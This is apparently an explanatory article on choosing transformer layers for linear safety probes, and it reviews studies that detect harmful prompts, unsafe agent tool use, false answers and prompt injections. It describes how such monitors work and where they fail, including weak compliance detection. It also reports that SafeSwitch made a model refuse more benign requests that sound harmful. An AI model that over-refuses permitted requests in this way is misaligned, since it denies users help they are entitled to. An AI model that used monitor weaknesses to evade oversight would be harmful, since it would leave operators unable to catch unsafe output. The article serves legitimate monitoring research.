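# Choosing Which Transformer Layer to Read Safety Signals From

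## What a layer, a hidden state and a probe are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. Hidden states carry information about what the text means, and often about whether someone is asking for something dangerous. Developers of safety systems therefore train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect harmful requests, harmful answers or unsafe actions from the hidden states at a given layer. A model has dozens of layers, so the developer must pick one or combine several.

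### One prompt on its way through the model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The prompt "How do I pick a lock?" would have about seven. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries in the Qwen3 family of open models, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that does not yet depend on the neighbouring tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026).

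Each layer has an attention part followed by a feedforward part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the two parts as reading from a running sum, the residual stream, and adding their results back to it. Attention moves information from one token to another, while the feedforward part works on a single token at a time. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and following the account in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), layer l does this to token i:

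a(i) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)]

h(i, l) = a(i) + Feedforward[a(i)]

The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. It equals the token's embedding plus everything that layers 1 to l have added. The list inside the attention brackets stops at i, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state for "pick" is therefore the same at every layer whether the prompt continues with "a lock" or "a card". Only the states from "lock" or "card" onwards can reflect what the person wants to pick.

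After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to select the next token.

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Qwen3-32B has 64, so "layer 22" is at a different relative depth in each. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, and it makes models easier to compare. Layer 22 is at 61% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger. Middle layers are roughly those between 40% and 80%, and late layers are those above 80%. In Qwen3-4B, layers 15 to 28 are middle and layers 29 to 36 are late. Papers use "middle" and "late" loosely, and they also number layers differently. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safer text generation, follows the widely used Hugging Face software, where entry 0 in the list of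 hidden states is the embedding and entry 20 is the output of the twentieth layer. A programmer who leaves out the embedding and numbers the layers from zero would call the twentieth layer "layer 19".

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of serving systems, divides the work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, usually in one pass, and computes its tokens' hidden states together. In decoding, it produces the answer one token per pass, and each new token must pass through all the layers before the next can start. A probe on the prompt therefore has its complete input by the end of prefill, before the user has received any of the answer, while a probe on the answer gets one new hidden state at a time and has to score unfinished text.

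### How a probe turns a hidden state into a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function σ gives 0.5 when the total is zero, and approaches 1 as the total becomes strongly positive and 0 as it becomes strongly negative.

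Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (1, −2, 0.5), and the probe had weights w = (0.8, −0.6, 0.4) and bias b = −1. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 0.8, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 2.2. Adding the bias gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. An operator would flag the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B does the same calculation with 4,096 weights.

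To train a probe, the developer runs labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer, and fits w and b by logistic regression so that the harmful texts score high. Training the probe does not change the model. A few thousand examples can be enough. *TRACE* trained its probes on between 3,084 and 3,970 answers of each kind, depending on the model. Each layer needs its own probe. Training the same kind of probe at every layer to compare the scores is called a layer sweep.

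A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at each layer, but the formula takes one vector. Pooling reduces the states to a single vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's state, because attention can have gathered information there from the entire text. In a chat model, the final token is often a formatting marker rather than part of what the user typed. Mean pooling averages the states of all the tokens. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean for prompts and answers. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which classifies records of AI agents using software tools, tries both methods and keeps whichever does better on validation data.

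Mean pooling can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. If 20 tokens of harmful instructions in a 2,000-token document each score +3 before the sigmoid and the rest score −1, the average is −0.96 and the probability is 0.28, so the instructions go undetected. Last-token pooling avoids this dilution, but it works only if the model has carried the relevant information to the last position.

When an answer reaches the user word by word, the rule for stopping it must work on partial text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) scores every token of an answer and stops the output when one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Attention carries information from the prompt into the answer tokens, so a classifier can score well in training by classifying the request alone. An early version of the system did this, and it correctly handled only 13.9% of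 test pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer.

### Measuring whether a monitor works

Suppose a probe checks 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, but a probe that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

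F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.71 for the harmful class and 0.96 for the harmless class, and the average of the two, the macro-F1, is 0.84. Jiao and colleagues report macro-F1 for safety datasets, where the classes are often unequal in size, because it gives both classes equal weight. But a single score doesn't show how far apart precision and recall are. In their tests on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels, the small safety classifier LlamaGuard3-1B had a precision of 90% and a recall of 54%, which means that nine in ten of its flags were right but it missed nearly half of the harmful texts.

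Unlike these figures, AUROC doesn't change with the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one. If three unsafe texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the unsafe text scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing layers, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use.

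The reason is that most real traffic is harmless. If a service received one million requests, 100 of them harmful, the probe from the table would catch 80 of the harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would also flag about 50,000 harmless requests, over 600 for every harmful one it caught. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, but the higher threshold needed for this also lowers recall, so the useful measure is the probe's recall at that threshold.

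Companies that run such monitors choose thresholds that keep false positives low. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set each classifier they compare so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose a threshold by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Test data with few borderline cases can make a probe's false positive rate look lower than it is. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set, and a threshold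 chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

### Probes and guard models

A probe can read the hidden states of the serving model, the one that answers the user. That model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds only its own sum, which takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, uses about 8 billion operations per token.

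Developers without access to the serving model's hidden states can put the probe on a separate, frozen model, whose weights they leave unchanged. Jiao and Anderson feed the full record of an agent's actions to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, run a single pass and apply a probe to the result. The second model generates no text, but the operator needs extra compute to run the pass.

The more common arrangement is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one version of Qwen3Guard that receives a written safety policy along with the conversation and writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The model generates this label as ordinary text, so it comes from the final layer like any other token. Some guard models replace the written label with a small classifier on top of the network. HaloGuard 2.0 and the streaming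 version of Qwen3Guard do this to score each token as it arrives. Such a classifier resembles a probe, except that training HaloGuard 2.0 also changes the underlying model.

On six benchmarks of agent behaviour, Jiao and Anderson measured a mean macro-F1 of 80.7% for a linear probe on Qwen3-4B and 62.3% for the best open guard model they tested. Most of that lead depended on the probe having trained on other examples from the same six benchmarks. When the researchers withheld each benchmark from training, the probe scored 62.6% and the guard model 61.1%. A probe that roughly equals a specialised guard model on unfamiliar data is still attractive for the compute it uses, but the larger gap is not a fair prediction of how the probe would perform in deployment.

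The design of a guard model that writes its label determines which layer is used. With a probe, researchers have to choose, and they choose differently. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states of all layers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes that use only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These probes reach an F1 of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others, but the paper lists as a limitation that earlier layers were not tested.

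## Why the last layer may not be the easiest to read

One reason to probe the final layer is that each layer builds on the ones before it, so the last hidden state ought to hold the most refined version of what a text means. Evidence for this view goes back to image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. The probes' error rate on validation images fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

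Some of that fall in error occurred because the later probes had more inputs. The researchers averaged each channel over the whole image, so the first probes worked from 256 numbers and the last from 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% between the eighth and thirteenth blocks, where the number of inputs stayed at 1,024, so depth mattered too.

The larger reservation is that Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to predict. Training directly pushes the last layer to make those categories linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio describe any separation in earlier layers as a by-product. A language model is trained to predict the next token, without harmfulness labels at its last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) remark in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that the final layer may be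 optimal for a single-task network without being optimal for a general-purpose one.

### Later layers hold no extra information about the input

Write H(l) for the hidden states of all tokens after layer l, and Y for the label, harmful or harmless. The mutual information I(Y; H(l)) is the number of bits by which knowing the states reduces uncertainty about the label. If half the texts are harmful, it can be at most one bit. Layer l+1 receives nothing except H(l) and applies fixed weights to it, so it cannot learn anything about the text that H(l) did not already contain:

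I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l))

The data-processing inequality implies that later layers cannot contain more information about the prompt than the embeddings, which already contain the whole prompt. This rules out one argument for reading late layers, that they hold more information about the prompt than earlier ones.

The inequality allows later layers to lose information, but in practice they seem to lose little or none. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token state. The proof assumes random starting weights, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient training, and its result can fail when numbers are rounded to lower precision. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with matching states. If every layer still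 identifies the prompt, a difference in probe accuracy between layers must come from how each layer arranges the information.

The inequality applies to all the states at a layer together, so a single token's state can still gain information with depth. This matters when a probe reads only the last token. The earlier prompt "How do I pick a lock?" and its variant "How do I pick a card?" both end in a question mark with the same embedding, so a last-token probe on the embeddings cannot distinguish them. In the first layer, attention can copy information from "lock" or "card" into the final position, making the two states differ. Later layers can add more, including the results of computation at other tokens. The last token's state at layer l+1 can therefore hold far more information than its own state at layer l, though no more than all the states at layer l combined.

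Averages can gain information too. "Please delete the copy and keep the original" and "Please keep the copy and delete the original" contain the same words, so they have the same average embedding in a model that adds no position signal to its embeddings. After some attention layers, the averages differ. A mean-pooled probe near the input is roughly a classifier of word counts, which can be enough to spot a text full of slurs but captures little about who is to do what. For both kinds of pooling, we have good reason to expect accuracy to rise through the early layers. This argument doesn't imply that accuracy keeps rising to the end, since Nikolaou and colleagues' result suggests that the last token identifies the entire prompt well before then.

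### What a simple classifier can extract

Alain and Bengio use a picture of a lion to show that having information is different from being able to use it. They print the picture beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to act.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this intuition into a definition. They fix a family V of classifiers that an observer is able to use, such as all linear probes, and compare two prediction losses:

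usable information = (lowest average loss without seeing X) − (lowest average loss when seeing X)

The loss for each example is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and both minimums are taken over the classifiers in V. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are harmful. The best classifier that ignores the text always answers 50%, so its loss is 1 bit per text. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.30 bits at layer 22 and 0.45 bits at layer 36, the two layers hold 0.70 and 0.55 bits of usable information. When V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies again. With a limited V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. A plain message and its encrypted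 version determine each other, but only the plain one helps a reader with limited computing power.

A small example shows how a layer can do the same. Suppose one number in a hidden state is +1 if a text tells someone to do something and −1 if it tells them not to, and a second is +1 if the action is dangerous and −1 if it is a precaution. "Mix the chemicals" gives (+1, +1) and "don't wear gloves" gives (−1, −1), and both are bad advice. "Don't mix the chemicals" and "wear gloves" have mixed signs and are harmless. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe in Xu and colleagues' sense gives each a 50% probability of being bad advice, so the usable information is zero, even though the two numbers together determine the label. Now suppose the feedforward part of a layer writes the product of the two numbers into a third. The product is +1 for bad advice and −1 for harmless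 advice, so a linear probe can read the label from it. If a later layer subtracts the product again, the best linear probe returns to 50% for every case, even though no information about the text has been lost at any point.

So readability can go up or down with depth, and it depends on the probe as much as on the layer. A small neural network used as a probe could compute the product itself, so it would work just as well on the earlier layer. In principle, more flexible probes reduce the differences in readability between layers, but they also overfit more easily when training data is limited.

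The invertibility results show that hidden states can contain information that is hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt exactly from the hidden states at one layer, but their algorithm needs the states at every position and recovers one token at a time, running candidates through the model until one reproduces the observed state. This takes far more computation than a linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum. Their paper leaves efficient recovery from the last token's state alone as an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which works from the last-layer states of GPT-2, also attributes the difficulty to computation, since the correct answer is unique.

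### How the last layers turn meaning into words

Training adjusts the whole network so that the final hidden state gives the correct next token a high score. Researchers can watch the prediction form by applying the model's scoring matrix to the hidden state after a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the technique unreliable on several model families, partly because layers represent the same feature in different ways. The paper's tuned lens first converts the state to the final layer's format, using a linear map learned separately for each layer. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens's predictions tended to improve from one layer to the next.

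The last layer of a language model is therefore the best one for next-token prediction, just as it was for image categories in ResNet-50. Belrose and colleagues also observed that the overall statistics of the hidden states drift gradually with depth and often change sharply at the final layer. A probe trained on that layer learns its weights from the new format, so the change is a problem only if it shrinks or scrambles the features that the probe needs.

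Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, offer evidence that something of this kind happens. They gave Llama-2 models short tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese after four solved examples, and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, they distinguish three phases:

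| Layers | Relative depth | What the logit lens finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 50% | Nearly uniform scores over the 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | A clear preference for the English word, "flower" |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | A shift to the Chinese word |

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the hidden state aligns with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, on a scale where a typical output token's own vector would get 100%. The alignment stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to about 30%. They conclude that the middle layers hold an abstract concept and much context that is irrelevant to the next word, and that the last layers drop whatever the next word does not require.

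If the last ten layers drop context, they would be a poor place for a safety probe, because whether a conversation concerns a weapon depends on the whole text, and the next token may only be "the". But Wendler and colleagues used tasks with one-word answers and did not train probes for properties of a whole text. The claim that context is dropped is an interpretation of the alignment curve. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right that the last state still identifies the prompt, the context can't vanish entirely. A more careful claim is that the last layers make the next word prominent and leave other features smaller or more tangled, which makes those features harder for a linear probe to read.

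### Middle layers on ordinary text tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the final layer with the others. It scored each layer's output as a representation of text on 32 English tasks from the standard Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent, grouping scientific papers by subject and judging whether two sentences mean the same. The models were Pythia and Llama 3, transformers that predict the next token; BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which uses a different mechanism from attention.

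In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. These figures slightly overstate the advantage, because picking the best of a dozen or more layers gives more chances for a high score than testing the final layer alone. Chance could explain a 2% gap more easily than a 16% gap. Only one of the 32 tasks, which concerns toxic online conversations, resembles a safety task, so the result is a good reason to test middle layers on safety data but doesn't show that they would work better there.

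Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. They take the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt and calculate how evenly the variation spreads over different directions. If p(j) is the share that falls in direction j, the entropy is

S = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

The entropy is high when many directions matter and low when a few dominate. In Pythia-410M it drops in the middle layers and recovers later. The researchers think the middle of the network has discarded low-level noise while keeping the meaning, and that next-token training causes the dip. They support this with image models. One trained to predict the next patch of a picture had the same dip and performed best at its middle layers, while four trained in other ways improved through the last layer. However, Odonnat and colleagues cite other vision studies in which intermediate layers perform best without next-patch training,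 so the contrast is less clear.

The language results don't fit the compression explanation well either. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat, yet intermediate layers outperform the final layer in both models. Compression therefore can't be necessary for intermediate layers to do better.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip in entropy to a single token. In many models, the hidden state of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows to a thousand or more times the usual length in the early layers and stays that large through the middle layers. Suppose a prompt has 99 ordinary tokens with states of length 1 and a first token with a state of length 1,000. Each token's share is proportional to its squared length, so the first token accounts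 for 1,000,000 parts out of 1,000,099, and the entropy is close to zero however the other 99 states are arranged. When the researchers removed the feedforward update that creates the oversized state in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to its normal 0.02.

This experiment gives stronger evidence of what causes the dip than Skean and colleagues' correlations do. It doesn't explain why middle layers classify better, because the first token's oversized state is nearly the same for every prompt and gives a probe no information about the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that this state also limits the mixing of tokens in the middle layers, and that roughly the last 15% of the network then refines the states for output, which would agree with Wendler and colleagues. The advantage of middle layers on text tasks is better established than any explanation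 of it. Because of the oversized state, a probe that averages over tokens should leave out the first one, as Odonnat and colleagues do with every special token.

### Layers that drive the output

A probe can succeed at a layer even if the model makes no use of the feature it finds there. To learn which layers affect the answer, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what happens. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, did this on six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt, replaced its states at one layer with those from the harmless prompt, and let the model continue. Their measure of a layer's influence is

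effect(l) = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(swapped at l) − P(harmless)|

P is the probability distribution over the next token, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary, which is at most 2. A positive effect means the swap moved the prediction towards that of the harmless prompt. The paper reports effects that are near zero in the middle layers, clearly positive in late layers and negative in the final layer. It concludes that late layers generate harmful content while the final layer acts as a gate.

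The reported effects, near zero in the middle layers and negative at the end, are impossible under the paper's own definition. The paper describes the swap as replacing the states of all tokens at the chosen layer. Everything after that layer depends only on those states, so the model should produce exactly the harmless prediction. The second distance would be zero, and the effect would be the same positive number at every layer. Different prompt lengths could complicate the swap, but the bomb and book prompts have the same number of words. For that pair, the paper still reports 0.26 at layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.08 at layer 27, the last one counting from zero. The actual procedure must have differed from the description. The predicted words are also strange, because the most likely next token was "calor" before the swap and "shelter" after it at layer 22, and neither looks like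 the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

This objection doesn't apply to the paper's results for parts of layers, because replacing only the feedforward update leaves the rest of the running sum in place. Those effects were also largest in late layers, at about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But swapping "bomb" for "book" changes the topic as well as the harmfulness, and a late layer that is determining the next word should respond to either change. When Ganguli and Moraffah pushed the states at the three most influential layers towards the harmless side, the models' defence against harmful prompts improved by only about 4%.

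Even a flawless version of the experiment would measure something different from what a monitor needs. Changing the model's behaviour requires knowing which layers drive the output, whereas flagging a request requires only a layer where harmful and harmless texts look different, provided the difference holds up on new data. Ganguli and Moraffah themselves suggest that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful and late layers use that information to shape the response. If so, a probe could detect the harm long before the layers with the largest effects.

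### When the final layer should win

The final layer is most likely to be the best one to read when the model has been trained for the probe's task. If a developer attaches a safety classifier to the last layer and updates the whole network, the training pressure that Alain and Bengio described applies to the safety label. This is the case for HaloGuard 2.0, whose training changes the underlying model, but not for a probe on a frozen chat model. For a guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" as text, the same pressure applies at the position just before the label, because the label is the next token there.

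A frozen model can come close to this without any training. If the prompt ends with a question such as "Is the request above harmful? Answer yes or no", the next token again corresponds to the label, and the last layers should sharpen the distinction as long as the model can answer correctly. Something similar happens by accident in chat models that refuse dangerous requests. Just before the answer begins, the final state has to favour the opening of either a refusal or a helpful reply, so a final-layer probe at that token may look excellent on requests that the model refuses. But the most important requests to detect are the harmful ones that the model is about to answer, and for those the final state favours a helpful reply.

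## Where detection accuracy peaks for different safety signals

The best depth depends on the safety signal. In unmodified models, detectors of unsafe agent actions and false answers worked best about 44% to 80% of the way through the layers, while detectors of self-harm posts and of harmful requests to chat models worked best in the last few layers. In studies of trained probes that report both scores, the best layer beat the final layer by at most four F1 points. Training a probe on the wrong label can lower its score by much more, so the first step is to decide what the monitor should predict.

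### Choosing the label

A request for help with a weapon is harmful whether or not the model answers it. An operator who wants to find abusive users needs to detect the request, while one who wants to prevent harmful answers also needs to know whether the model will comply. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, train one probe for each question. Their system, SafeSwitch, multiplies the two results:

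P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies)

If the first probe gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.2, the product is 0.18, and SafeSwitch does nothing because the model will probably refuse anyway. If the second probe gives 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so SafeSwitch adds a trained correction to the matrix that scores output tokens. This pushes the model towards refusing and explaining why. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful instructions in 45 categories, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% on its own and 7% under SafeSwitch. The system also made the model more cautious with harmless requests that sound harmful, where its score fell from 73.5 to 62.5.

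A single probe trained directly on whether the answer would be harmful scored at least four points lower than the request and compliance probes used together. The two labels are also best read at different positions. When Han and colleagues let the model write a few tokens before reading its hidden state, the compliance probe improved but the request probe became much worse. The start of an answer is good evidence of whether the model is complying, but it adds no information about the request. Combining a request probe at the end of the prompt with a compliance probe three tokens into the answer gave an F1 above 90%.

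For false answers, the label depends on the model as well as the text. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) train detectors to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, so that a system can send doubtful questions to a stronger model. To label the questions, they had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with reference answers. On one set of professional multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 37% of the time and LLaMA-2-7B 15%, so the same question often has different labels for the two models. The researchers expect their detector to detect when a model is unsure, but not when it has confidently learned something false from its training data.

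For agents, we also need to distinguish harmful content from unsafe tool use, as Jiao and Anderson do in their work on TACIT, a probe on agent records. Harmful content is visible in a request or an action, while unsafe tool use depends on the context. For example, a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The payment may have the right amount and recipient, and no message in the record looks harmful by itself.

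Jiao and Anderson tested whether a detector for one of the two kinds of harm also detects the other. They took records from a single benchmark, removed the direction that separates unsafe records in general from safe ones, and trained a detector for each kind on what remained. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The test is stricter than ordinary use, because a deployed detector would keep the shared direction. Even so, a developer who needs to catch both kinds should include both in the training data.

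Other studies classify text regardless of what the model does next. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) detects social media posts about self-harm. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) detects harmful prompts and prompt injections, which are attempts to make a chatbot depart from its operator's instructions. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful prompts from ordinary ones by how uncertain the model is about each next token.

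### Which depths to expect

The table gives the best layer for each signal. The scores come from different datasets and metrics, so only the gap within a row is evidence about depth.

| Signal | Model | Pooling | Best layer | Best score | Final-layer score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agent records (Jiao and Anderson) | Qwen3-4B | Last token and mean, joined | 22 of 36 (61%) | Macro-F1 80.9% | 79.0% | 1.9 points |
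| False answers (Bhatnagar and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Learned weighting of tokens | About 20 of 28 (71%) | AUROC 0.877 | Lower, shown only as a curve | – |
| Harmful prompts (Sawtell and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 1B | Not stated | 7 of 16 (44%) | F1 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| Prompt injection (Sawtell and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Not stated | 12 of 24 (50%) | F1 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Harmful prompts, trend in uncertainty (Nikolenko and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Trend across tokens | 26, counting from 0 to 31 (81%) | AUROC 0.947 | 0.865 | 0.082 |
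| Harmful prompts, average uncertainty (Nikolenko and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean across tokens | 31, the final layer | AUROC 0.912 | 0.912 | 0 |
| Self-harm posts, X-Sensitive (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros) | Gemma-3-4B | Last token | 34 of 34 (100%) | AUROC 0.817 | 0.817 | 0 |
| Self-harm posts, SH-Detection (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros) | Llama 3.2-3B | Last token | 27 of 28 (96%) | AUROC 0.972 | Shown only as a curve | – |
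| Harmful requests and compliance (Han and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token | Last few layers | F1 above 85% | Shown only as a curve | – |

For agent records, a good first guess is a layer at 50% to 60% depth. The best depth for detecting false answers varies more widely and depends on the model. The last few layers are a better guess for predicting whether a chat model will comply and for detecting self-harm posts with small models. For harmful prompts, the best layer has ranged from the middle to the end, so there is no clear first guess.

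### Agent actions and false answers

Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B on records from six benchmarks. They standardised each number in the hidden state and used validation data to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. The chosen probe combined the last token's state with the average over all tokens, for 5,120 inputs in total. Validation macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9% at layer 22 and fell to 79.0% at layer 36. Using the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, they selected layer 16 of 32. For harmful prompts and answers, Jiao and colleagues had also found a peak in the middle layers, at about 79%.

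A decline of 1.9 points is small. On the separate test set of 1,900 records, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's score is also ±1.9 points. The layer comparison used about four times as many records and scored every layer on the same ones, so it should be less noisy. But picking the highest of 36 scores exaggerates the peak slightly. The figures are also averages over benchmarks on which the probe's test score ranged from 65% to 95%. The best layer for one kind of incident could differ from the best layer for the average.

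Each of Jiao and Anderson's matched pairs contains two records with the same messages and the same final action. The records differ only in the schema of the tool that the agent calls, which describes the tool's inputs. In one pair, an agent logs in to Twitter with a user's password. The safe schema calls the inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe schema calls them "u" and "p" and omits the descriptions, so nothing marks which input is secret.

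The researchers measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe record gets a higher score than the safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The outputs of three guard models scored at or below chance on 180 such pairs. At each layer, the researchers then calculated the average difference between the last-token states of unsafe and safe records, and used that direction to rank held-out pairs. Rank accuracy reached 0.94 inside the guard models and 0.98 inside general-purpose models. It was highest in intermediate layers and declined towards the final layers.

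Jiao and Anderson tested whether the direction responds to any damaged schema by making the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the edited record above the original in only 54% of pairs, compared with 98% when the edit affected the called tool. The model's hidden state therefore connects the tool's description to the agent's action, a connection that a list of the words in the record would not capture.

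The contrast between 0.98 and chance still overstates the effect of depth. The researchers calculated the internal direction from labelled examples of this kind of edit, but used the guard models as released. A guard model might also reasonably classify a login with a badly described tool as safe, since the agent does the same thing in both versions. A fairer comparison is between the same kind of direction at the best and final layers. The curve is lower at the final layer, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

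The output is much more accurate for harmful content. Jiao and Anderson matched 258 pairs of records in which the agent faced the same scenario but gave a harmful answer in one and a safe answer in the other. The guard models' outputs ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly, and the best layer of Qwen3-4B ranked 73% correctly. An operator worried mainly about openly harmful text therefore has less reason to expect a large gain from reading a middle layer.

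False answers are also easiest to predict from a layer before the last, but the best layer varies by model. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector at each layer on about 5,800 questions from the WebQuestions dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose with small fluctuations to 0.877 around layer 20, then gradually fell. In LLaMA-2-7B, it peaked around layer 14 of 32, or 44%. In Gemma-3-4B, the curve was uneven and peaked around layer 28 of the 35 that the researchers count, or 80%. The dataset and method were the same for all three models, so the best layer in one model family is a poor guide to the best layer in another.

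Bhatnagar and colleagues think the last layers discard signs of uncertainty because the model doesn't need them to choose the next token. But the information may still be present and only harder to extract, and the same caveat applies to Wendler and colleagues' similar account. The standard detector in *DRIFT* is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters that reads the states of all the tokens, so the difficulty isn't limited to linear probes.

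Using a middle layer for safety classification predates these studies. In December 2024, Sawtell and colleagues described LEC, a method that removes the later layers of a small model and trains a linear classifier on the remaining layers' output. They reported that middle layers usually did best, though the differences were small, at 0 to 2 points of F1 for harmful prompts and 1 to 4 points for prompt injection. When they sorted harmful prompts into as many as 65 categories, no layer was clearly best.

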